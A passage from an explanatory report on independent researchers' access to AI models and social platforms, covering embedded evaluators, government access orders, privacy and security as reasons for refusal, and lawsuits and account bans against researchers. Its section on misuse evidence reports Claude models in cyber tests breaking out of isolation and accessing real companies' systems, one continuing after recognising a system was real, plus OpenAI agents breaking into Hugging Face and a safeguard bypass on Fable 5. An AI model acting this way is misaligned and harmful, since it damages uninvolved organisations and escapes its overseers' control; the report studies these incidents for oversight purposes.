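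OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem really able to talk to employees. She adds that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots. The academics in Meta's election study had this problem, since they could hardly ask about data or changes they had never heard of. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

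Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Evaluators who are allowed to interview employees will learn less from them if they are afraid.

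Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an employee who needed her manager's advance approval for most conversations and could not read the company's internal messages would have trouble doing her job.

### Who decides what the evaluators publish

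In September, OpenAI released principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are common in security research because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. A delay is a much smaller concession than a veto, provided it has a limit.

The rules for Apollo are the most detailed. Apollo writes the two reports and reaches its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

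A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that information was missing, but probably not that the monitoring system had been off.

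Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Such a right would have helped in the dispute over the election study, since readers would have been more cautious if the researchers had clearly explained what they could not check. But evaluators can explain only the gaps they know about.

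Apollo therefore controls its conclusions, while OpenAI has considerable influence over the evidence that the public sees. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its work at the company. A better test of these arrangements will come when an evaluator reaches a damaging conclusion about a problem that the public has not already heard of.

These arrangements are also easy to end. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI can stop the access by not arranging another round. That would do some damage to its reputation, since it made its promise publicly and its rival has made the same one. But Facebook had also publicly announced its partnership with Social Science One, and the risk of embarrassment did not make it deliver the data on time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators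 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### When a government ends access

A government can also force a company to withdraw access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day.

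A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic chose to switch the models off rather than try to separate its customers by nationality, so an American researcher in Boston lost access even though the order was about foreigners. She could still use Anthropic's other models, but she could not have learned from them how Fable 5 behaved.

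Researchers had no notice and no obvious remedy. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so even the company had trouble answering it. Two days later, 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to end the restrictions and use a transparent process in future, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. Whether the government's security reasons were sound is separate from whether it gave researchers a way to contest them.

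Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reports that there were about 20 such customers and quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI said it did not want such approval to become the long-term default.

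Fable 5 became available again on 30 June, after an 18-day ban. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations approved by the government. A researcher in Paris or Nairobi therefore regained access to Fable 5 but not to Mythos 5.

Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and an unlikely security risk, could not rely on an invitation from Anthropic. It had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but in June it learned that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine. Other participants, including the American industrial security firm Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview. The government's order had not named that model, and Anthropic did not explain how it was deciding who kept access.

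The episode also complicates the claim that developers gain when researchers find flaws for free. The government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed minor, but it lost its two newest models for more than two weeks. If a report of a modest flaw can lead to a ban, developers have more reason to fear people who look for flaws and to insist that they report to the company first.

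### The rules of November 2026

Two changes in November narrowed access in more ordinary ways. Anthropic's updated usage policy, which took effect on 12 November, bars the use of Claude in regions the company does not support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that the policy also bars organisations headquartered or legally registered in those regions, and any organisation controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

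Anthropic calls the 2026 update a clarification, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had already tightened the rules for companies from restricted regions. The Decoder reported that the 2025 rule covered groups under majority Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control and took effect immediately. Customers had 35 days' notice of the 2026 update. The policy is based on where an organisation is and who controls it, so it excludes researchers at a Chinese university whatever they want to study. They can still download open models from DeepSeek or Z.ai, but they could not check an American finding about Claude within the rules.

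Since 20 November, intermediaries that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's review and approval. The rule covers model routers and gateways, which pass users' requests to models from various developers. Their operators must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its own features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

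The rule still lets researchers query a model through their own accounts, but it could make some other research depend on OpenAI's consent. A team that wanted to repeat WildChat today, with a free chatbot connected to OpenAI's API, would be giving other people direct access to the model, so it would probably need OpenAI's approval before collecting any conversations. OpenAI may well approve such a project.

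## Privacy and security as reasons for refusing access

Companies usually give a respectable reason when they refuse or withdraw access. The fourth premise of the argument for a repeat was that such a reason is always available. But the company may also be acting on that reason, and if so, the refusal may be right.

Suppose an outside auditor asks a hospital for its surgical records. If the records name patients, the hospital has a sound reason to refuse. That reason doesn't justify refusing to tell the auditor how many patients died on each ward, since those counts contain no names. If the hospital refuses the auditor everything while selling the named records to a drug company, privacy is probably a pretext, even though it is still a good reason to keep medical records secret.

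Calling a reason a pretext is a claim about motive, and outsiders can rarely observe a company's motives. They can ask four questions about its conduct instead:

- Does the rule also bind paying customers and business partners?
- Could a narrower measure have dealt with the danger?
- Did the decision follow findings the company disliked?
- Does an independent authority, such as a regulator or a court, accept the reason?

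No single piece of evidence settles whether privacy or security is a company's real reason for refusing access. Timing is the weakest evidence, because if a team publishes unflattering findings every two months, anything the company does to it will come soon after one. A company that overlooks a narrower measure may simply have acted in haste. Exempting customers from the restriction is harder to justify on privacy or security grounds, because their access usually creates the same danger.

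### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University wanted to know which political ads Facebook showed to whom. Facebook ran a public library of political ads, but Edelson said thousands were missing from it. Her team wrote a browser extension called Ad Observer, which volunteers installed. It copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one, and sent both to the university. The team combined these with Facebook's data on a website, Ad Observatory, where journalists could search political ads by state, race and funder.

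On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the team's accounts. Clark (2021) defended the company's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension scraped Facebook without permission, evaded its detection systems, and collected data about people who had not installed it. He added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, had imposed that order in 2019, with a $5 billion fine, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Readers of Clark's post could easily have concluded that the order required Facebook to disable the accounts.

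The FTC rejected that suggestion two days later. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that it was "inaccurate", which Facebook had by then acknowledged. He wrote that the order let Facebook make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

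Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor, explained that the order didn't apply because it governed what Facebook shared with outsiders, and here the volunteers were sharing what they had seen themselves. A Facebook spokesperson then made the weaker claim that the order required Facebook to have a privacy programme, and that the programme banned automated collection. But the ban was in Facebook's own terms of service, under which Facebook could have given permission for the collection.

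Levine did not decide whether the extension endangered anyone's privacy, and said that the FTC does not resolve individual disputes of this kind. The best evidence on the privacy question comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension collected ads and their targeting data, but no personal posts and nothing about users' friends. Mozilla was not neutral, since Facebook had disabled one of Mozilla's transparency tools in 2019. But the extension's code was public, so Facebook could have pointed to any part that collected too much.

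Facebook said the extension might expose people who had liked or commented on an ad. Edelson replied that it read only what was inside the ad's frame. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2021), three senators asked whether the "users" who had not consented were in fact advertisers. If they were, the privacy claim was much weaker, because someone who pays to show a political message to thousands of strangers has little reason to expect that it will go unrecorded.

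Facebook offered an alternative, a dataset on how advertisers had targeted their ads before the 2020 election. Clark called it more comprehensive than the scraped data and said the researchers had declined it. But it covered only three months and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen, so a campaign that sent slightly different messages to many small groups could have been missing from the data. Facebook could also have asked the team to change the extension. The team made the changes that Mozilla requested.

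The suspension also did little to address the stated danger to the privacy of anyone whose data the extension might have collected. Volunteers could keep using the extension, because it ran in their browsers and didn't need the researchers' accounts. The team lost access to the ad library's data and CrowdTangle, which Facebook had already judged safe to share. The suspension may still have been meant to deter others from scraping.

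The timing supports both sides. Facebook objected in the summer of 2020, before the team had launched the tool, so it was not reacting to findings. It sent a formal demand in October, shortly before the presidential election, but gave the team until 30 November to comply. The suspension came eight months after that deadline, while the team was preparing its study of misinformation.

Observers disagreed about Facebook's motives. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* judged that the company was right about the core issue but handled almost everything about it wrongly. A writer who had discussed such research with Facebook employees for years concluded in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research* that the company also considered the effect on its reputation and finances.

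Facebook's claim about the FTC order was false. Its privacy concern seems sound but too broadly applied. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had good reason to police tools that copied data from its site, but this tool seems to have taken nothing from bystanders. Facebook later added more detailed targeting information to its own ad library, which suggests that publishing such information was not very dangerous. The public evidence doesn't show whether privacy was also a pretext, because it doesn't reveal what Facebook's managers said to each other before the suspension.

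### The companies that buy the same data

Few businesses want to collect political ads from volunteers' screens, so it is hard to say whether Facebook would have treated a customer better than it treated the NYU team. The contrast between customers and researchers is clearer for social media posts. In *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't*, Silverman (2025), who co-founded CrowdTangle and used to run it, describes a market of more than 250 commercial tools that track what people say online. Basic packages cost about $500 a month and the most expensive about $8,000. One supplier, Meltwater, reported revenue of $439 million in 2022 and had more than 27,000 clients.

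Silverman and a colleague interviewed 21 of these suppliers while posing as customers. Some had agreements with platforms such as X, Meta and LinkedIn. Many scraped the platforms or bought data from others who did, and one supplier's representative said it had found ways to get more data even after Facebook added restrictions.

If a platform has agreed to the sale of users' posts to companies, that undermines privacy as a reason for refusing researchers, because a post reveals the same things about its author whether a shampoo company or a political scientist reads it. Unauthorised commercial scraping is weaker evidence against the privacy reason, since a platform may want to stop it and fail. Academics are easier to catch because they publish their methods under their own names.

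### The reasons AI developers give

AI developers can cite privacy when someone asks for chat records, which need their own protections. For most other requests, they say instead that criminals could misuse the model, rivals could copy it, or outsiders would learn trade secrets.

Platforms have also cited trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024), in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, recall that in 2021 Facebook withheld its internal research on teenagers' mental health from senators and called it proprietary. They explain that companies can easily make such claims because American law treats as a trade secret roughly any information that others in the industry don't know and can't readily find out, that could be valuable to competitors, and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Companies often don't have to substantiate the claim.

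Much of what happens inside an AI company fits the definition of a trade secret, including some evidence of danger. For example, a training method that made a model both more capable and more deceptive would be a trade secret, but the public would also have good reason to want to know about it.

### Evidence that the danger is real

The misuse reason has much better evidence behind it than Facebook's complaint about the extension. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the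 model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers run these tests so often that rare accidents are likely. The models lacked the filters that Anthropic puts on its public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

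AISI, which does not sell models, also had an incident when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

These incidents are also a reason not to leave testing to the developer. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment (behaviour contrary to what the developer intends) this severe. In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

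A test of an AI agent can damage a company unconnected to the researcher or the developer, so a developer may have to refuse some tests even by researchers it trusts completely. Social media research had no equivalent danger. At worst, Ad Observer could have leaked information about people on Facebook.

This reason applies only to tests in which the model can act on other people's systems, not to someone typing medical questions into a chatbot. It also doesn't favour a developer's own tests over independent ones, because Anthropic had commissioned the tests that reached the three organisations. Anyone who runs such tests, including the developer, needs a secure environment.

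### Anthropic's halt to cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it found the first suspicious records. It soon restarted the ones it ran itself, but outside evaluators of unreleased models had to wait several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that their tests had resumed.

Under the new conditions in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators must isolate the test by default, check the isolation beforehand, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it throughout.

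On the favourable reading, Anthropic believed the reason it gave. It halted its own tests as well as other people's, paused some of its training, and published the embarrassing facts itself. Within 39 days it replaced the halt with narrower conditions, which it says it also follows. AISI's incident is independent evidence that the danger was real, and Anthropic planned to have METR review its own incidents.

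A sceptic could object that outside evaluators waited longer than Anthropic's staff. Selected partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no pause for them. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing their rules. It says cyber evaluations are unusually risky because they reward persistence and run many thousands of times. That is a plausible reason to treat evaluators differently from partners, but it doesn't show that the partners were safe. The new conditions also give Anthropic a say in the design of some tests, since evaluators who need internet access must first work out with the company whether the test can be done safely.

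The favourable reading fits the halt itself better, but what came next is harder to judge. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not been able to test, although similar American bodies had. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

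Later that month, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A US official said this was because "they're American companies". The request resembles the restrictions of June 2026 more than a response to an accident. A government might want to test first to limit leaks, but the official's explanation was not about any danger in letting AISI test at the same time. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had received no reply by publication.

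### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI limits the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, to a small group of approved testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI began screening users this way in February, with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* reports that the programme came with $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

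A model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so it makes sense to give it to defenders first. Blocking only the advanced requests is also narrower than withholding the whole model. OpenAI announced the limits before the public could use Astra, so they weren't punishment for an unwelcome paper. De Zoete says that AISI, which is independent of OpenAI, tested Astra before its release, though that doesn't mean AISI endorsed every limit.

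The doubt is about how OpenAI chooses approved users. A security firm may want to use Astra to protect its clients, while an academic may want to measure how much damage the unrestricted model could do and publish the answer. If OpenAI screens applicants only for trustworthiness, both should have a fair chance of approval. If it prefers customers to critics, security is a pretext for some of its refusals, though a sound reason for others. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many applicants of each kind OpenAI had turned down, and why.

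### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer supply this reasoning as plain text. Competitors could use it to train copies, and it can reveal how a model's safety mechanisms work or contain harmful information that the final answer leaves out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that copied models often lose the original's safety training. Developers therefore have safety reasons as well as commercial ones for withholding the reasoning.

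Researchers lose a good deal when they cannot see a model's reasoning, as Anthropic's own investigation shows. In the four runs that affected one of the three organisations, Claude's written reasoning showed that it eventually recognised the system as real. This recognition did not lead it to stop the attack in any of the four runs, and in two of them it then persuaded itself that the real company must be part of the exercise. Someone who saw only the model's actions could not have told whether it was mistaken or reckless.

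Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Outsiders who can't read the reasoning can't look for signs that this has happened.

Paying customers don't get the full text of the reasoning either, so the companies did not single out researchers. It is less clear whether they could have taken a narrower measure. *Hiding in Plain Sight* tests one alternative, publishing the reasoning after altering the sentences that matter most to the answer, so that copies trained on it perform worse. This would harm research because it would spoil the most informative parts.

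A better alternative is to show the model's actual reasoning to vetted researchers who promise not to train models on it. Anthropic already asks its outside cyber evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, so some outsiders presumably can read it. The companies therefore have a sound reason to hide the reasoning from the public, but a much weaker one to hide it from every independent researcher. Only the companies are well placed to measure how much copying the secrecy prevents, so outsiders can't say how much protection the companies would lose by giving vetted researchers access.

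### Trade secrets and evaluators' reports

Developers also cite trade secrets to control what embedded evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over these publications and feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

The talks also covered narrower measures, such as having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two competing companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets without affecting what evaluators write about safety. Letting the company approve the report would also protect secrets, but the company could then remove criticism.

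Anthropic disputed Reuters' description. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. New evaluators may well make more mistakes about what is confidential. But Anthropic could correct those mistakes by commenting on a draft and redacting particular facts, so that risk doesn't explain why it needs to approve the whole report. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text.

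A company can influence a report without giving a reason. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote about the Hugging Face attack. The two groups said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

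Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors and for making METR's assessment narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The different terms could reflect different tasks, since someone studying a training run needs different records from someone checking OpenAI's safety tests. But readers of a report can't tell whether a blacked-out passage contained a valuable technique or an embarrassing fact, so someone outside the company would have to read the passage to check.

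### How clinical trials share sensitive data

Medicine has faced the same two reasons for refusing access. Clinical trials produce detailed health records of individual patients, and drug companies regard some of their trial documents as trade secrets. Morten and colleagues describe three institutions that nevertheless give outsiders access.

BioLINCC, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds patient-level data from trials on heart, lung and blood diseases. Companies that accept NIH funding for such research have to contribute data. To get access, researchers submit a plan and sign an agreement that requires them to publish their findings and forbids them to identify patients, pass on the data or use it commercially. Anyone who breaks the agreement risks losing future access. Researchers published more than 250 articles from data they obtained between 2000 and 2016,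 and nobody has reported misuse of data covered by these agreements.

The Yale Open Data Access Project, or YODA, does similar work for data that companies contribute voluntarily. Yale decides who gets the data without the company's involvement, and in difficult cases asks two independent scientists for their opinion. Researchers do have to show the company their findings before publication. Johnson & Johnson shared 200 trials through YODA between 2014 and 2018, and one resulting study criticised exaggerated claims about schizophrenia drugs.

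Health Canada, the Canadian drug regulator, has published trial documents since 2019. Companies redact confidential business information, but the regulator defines what counts as confidential. By March 2024 the programme covered more than 600 drugs and devices. Researchers used the programme to show that regulators had approved the painkiller OxyContin in the 1990s without evaluating the risk of misuse and addiction.

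An independent body could make the same kind of decision about AI. It could let approved researchers read a model's full reasoning, or test the model without its cyber safeguards, in a secure facility where they could not copy anything out or reach the internet. The developer could object to a project, but it would have to explain the danger to a body with no stake in the developer's reputation. The body could also read the passages that a developer wanted to redact from an evaluator's report.

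The comparison with medicine has limits. An AI agent could break into other computers during testing, so a facility for testing agents would need much stronger containment than Yale's servers, which hold data from finished trials. Drug companies also have patents, which protect a drug even after its trial data are public. An AI developer may have no comparable protection if its methods leak, so a careless researcher could do it more harm.

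Publishing refusals would be cheaper than building a facility. Suppose a developer approved 80 of 100 requests from security firms and 10 of 100 from academics. The difference would not prove bias, because the academics might have had weaker security or asked for riskier tests. But if the developer also published a short reason for each refusal, outsiders could check whether it had approved security firms despite the same problem. The developer could leave out applicants' names and any technical detail that would help an attacker.

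Experience in medicine suggests that publication rules also need enforcement. American law requires many companies and universities to report clinical trial results on a public website, but for years the authorities did little when they failed to comply. When the Food and Drug Administration sent a few dozen short letters about missing results, more than 90% of the recipients supplied the results, typically within weeks.

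## Account bans, legal threats and protection for researchers

A company that closes a researcher's account or threatens to sue her may be retaliating, which means acting against her because of her research or its findings. It may also be enforcing a rule as it would against anyone, or it may have made a mistake.

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 500 requests for malware, publishes the results and loses her account a week later. If the company also bans people who send such requests and publish nothing, it is enforcing a rule. If an automated filter flagged her as a criminal, and the company restores her account when she complains, the ban was a mistake. She can't easily tell which happened, because she doesn't know how the company has treated other users.

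Companies rarely admit to retaliation, and outsiders seldom see the best evidence of it, internal messages, without a lawsuit or a leak. The company's demands are easier to observe. A company worried about its data will ask the researcher to stop collecting it and delete what she has. If it wants compensation for customers it lost because of her report, it is objecting to the report. Even when the researcher did break the rules, the company may be retaliating, since it can overlook a breach for years and act on it only after she embarrasses it.

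### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The best-documented case from social media involves the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a small non-profit with offices in London and Washington. In November 2022 it disputed Elon Musk's claim that hate speech on Twitter had fallen since he bought the company. In February 2023 it estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X (formerly Twitter) sued CCDH on 31 July 2023.

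Twitter's terms banned scraping without consent, and CCDH had written in its own report that it collected tweets with a scraping tool. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to search Brandwatch, a commercial service that analyses posts under a licence from X. X accused CCDH of breach of contract, of causing Brandwatch to breach its own contract with X, and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars, mostly for lost advertising, and said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications.

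Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. In his *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), he wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's lawyer had told him it was about data security and, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*, about protecting users' privacy. Breyer based his view on X's complaint, which criticised CCDH's methods and conclusions at length and sought damages for the effect of its publications. Yet X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the publications were false.

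Breyer's legal grounds were narrower than that remark. The hacking claim failed because the CFAA covers only losses from technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X had spent its money on lawyers and an internal investigation. The data was on Brandwatch's servers, and X did not allege that anyone had altered or deleted it. On the other claims, he held that X could not recover damages for what advertisers chose to do after reading CCDH's work. He struck those claims under a California law against lawsuits meant to silence people, which lets courts end weak cases early when they target speech on public issues.

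Researchers' advocates welcomed the ruling, but one overstated its reach. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation claims that the law protects anyone who scrapes public websites and publishes newsworthy information from them. Breyer never decided whether CCDH had accessed Brandwatch without authorisation, and a researcher whose scraper crashed a company's servers would have caused the kind of loss that the CFAA covers.

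An AI developer that sued someone for getting a chatbot to break its rules would probably face the same difficulty as X, because a forbidden answer doesn't damage the model or the computers it runs on. But other courts don't have to follow Breyer, and X has appealed. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X at a hearing on 30 September 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by the end of November, more than three years after X sued.

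### Threats that never reach a verdict

A company can stop a study without going to court. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, began studying how Instagram decides which pictures people see. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds and sent the data to the researchers. More than 1,500 people took part, according to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. Facebook, Instagram's owner, told the group that the project broke Instagram's terms and raised privacy concerns. It said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter.

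AlgorithmWatch took this as a thinly veiled threat and ended the project on 13 July 2021, three weeks before Facebook suspended the NYU Ad Observatory team. Facebook denied to the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had threatened a lawsuit, and said it had repeatedly tried to find a way to continue the work without violating privacy. Both accounts could be honest, since the quoted phrase doesn't mention a lawsuit, but a small organisation that receives it from one of the world's largest companies has good reason to think of one. The case is therefore good evidence that legal pressure deters researchers, but weak evidence that Facebook was retaliating, because Facebook also objected to how AlgorithmWatch collected data.

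Researchers give up so early because the expected cost of a lawsuit can far exceed the cost of the research, even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Suppose a project costs $300 in queries and has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend (these numbers are invented). The expected legal cost is $5,000. A large university might accept that risk, but defending the lawsuit could bankrupt a non-profit with an annual budget of $400,000, even if its lawyers were confident of winning.

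X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) seems to have deterred researchers it did not name. In September 2023, two months after X sued, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters. Silicon UK reports that 104 of them feared X would sue them too. Respondents also described more than 100 studies of X that had been cancelled, paused or redirected. Fear of lawsuits cannot be blamed for all of these, because X had also ended free academic access to its API that year, as Dang reported for Reuters. Researchers with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

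The Californian law that helped CCDH doesn't protect researchers everywhere. X is also suing Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over an article X considers defamatory. A Californian judge had ordered X to stop, but an appeal court lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to try to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

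Researchers can also face lawsuits from people outside the company they study. Two activists sued Stanford University and researchers who had tracked election rumours on social media, accusing them of conspiring with the government to censor posts. In November 2026, an appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case. One of the researchers they sued estimates in Agents of Influence's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the legal fees came to millions of dollars over three and a half years. Even if the true figure were a fraction of that, most research groups could not afford it.

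Researchers who lose an account are less likely to get help from the courts. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, said in 2023 that he was suing X for closing his account after he published findings about far-right influence on the platform. In October 2026, a US appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. Konnath (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, explains that the court treated Meta as a publisher, which Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects from such claims. An AI developer might not have that protection, because it sells its own model's answers rather than publishing what other people write. But its terms usually give it broad rights to close accounts.

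### Suspensions at AI companies

The main evidence that AI companies have banned researchers dates from March 2024. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the accounts of people doing public interest research, and that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check whether those suspensions were retaliation, ordinary enforcement or mistakes.

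Their account of how suspensions affect research rests on informal discussions, which they call an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who never started such research or were too worried about the law to continue. It could therefore understate the deterrent. It could also overstate it, because people who had been suspended had more reason to talk about it than people who had tested models for years without trouble. Their paper also notes that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

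They did describe one case openly. In January 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, published an article showing that Midjourney could produce near-copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is one of the 23 authors who cite the case.

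Midjourney had also changed its terms to warn that it would "come find You and collect that money from You" if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money. Longpre and colleagues read this as a penalty for research into copying. The warning is aimed at people who infringe, and an image company has an ordinary reason to discourage them. But the only way to show that a model will reproduce a film still is to make it do so, and a researcher doing this looks like any other infringer to Midjourney's systems. The repeated suspensions and new terms came around the time of an embarrassing investigation, so retaliation is plausible, but it is unproven.

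Longpre and colleagues also compared seven developers' policies as they stood in early 2024. The table shows the parts that matter most to someone who has lost an account.

| Developer | Protects tests for harmful or unwanted answers | Explains why it blocked a user | Lets users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | No, only security research | No | No |
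| Meta | No, only security and privacy research | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows them, without a legal promise | No | No |

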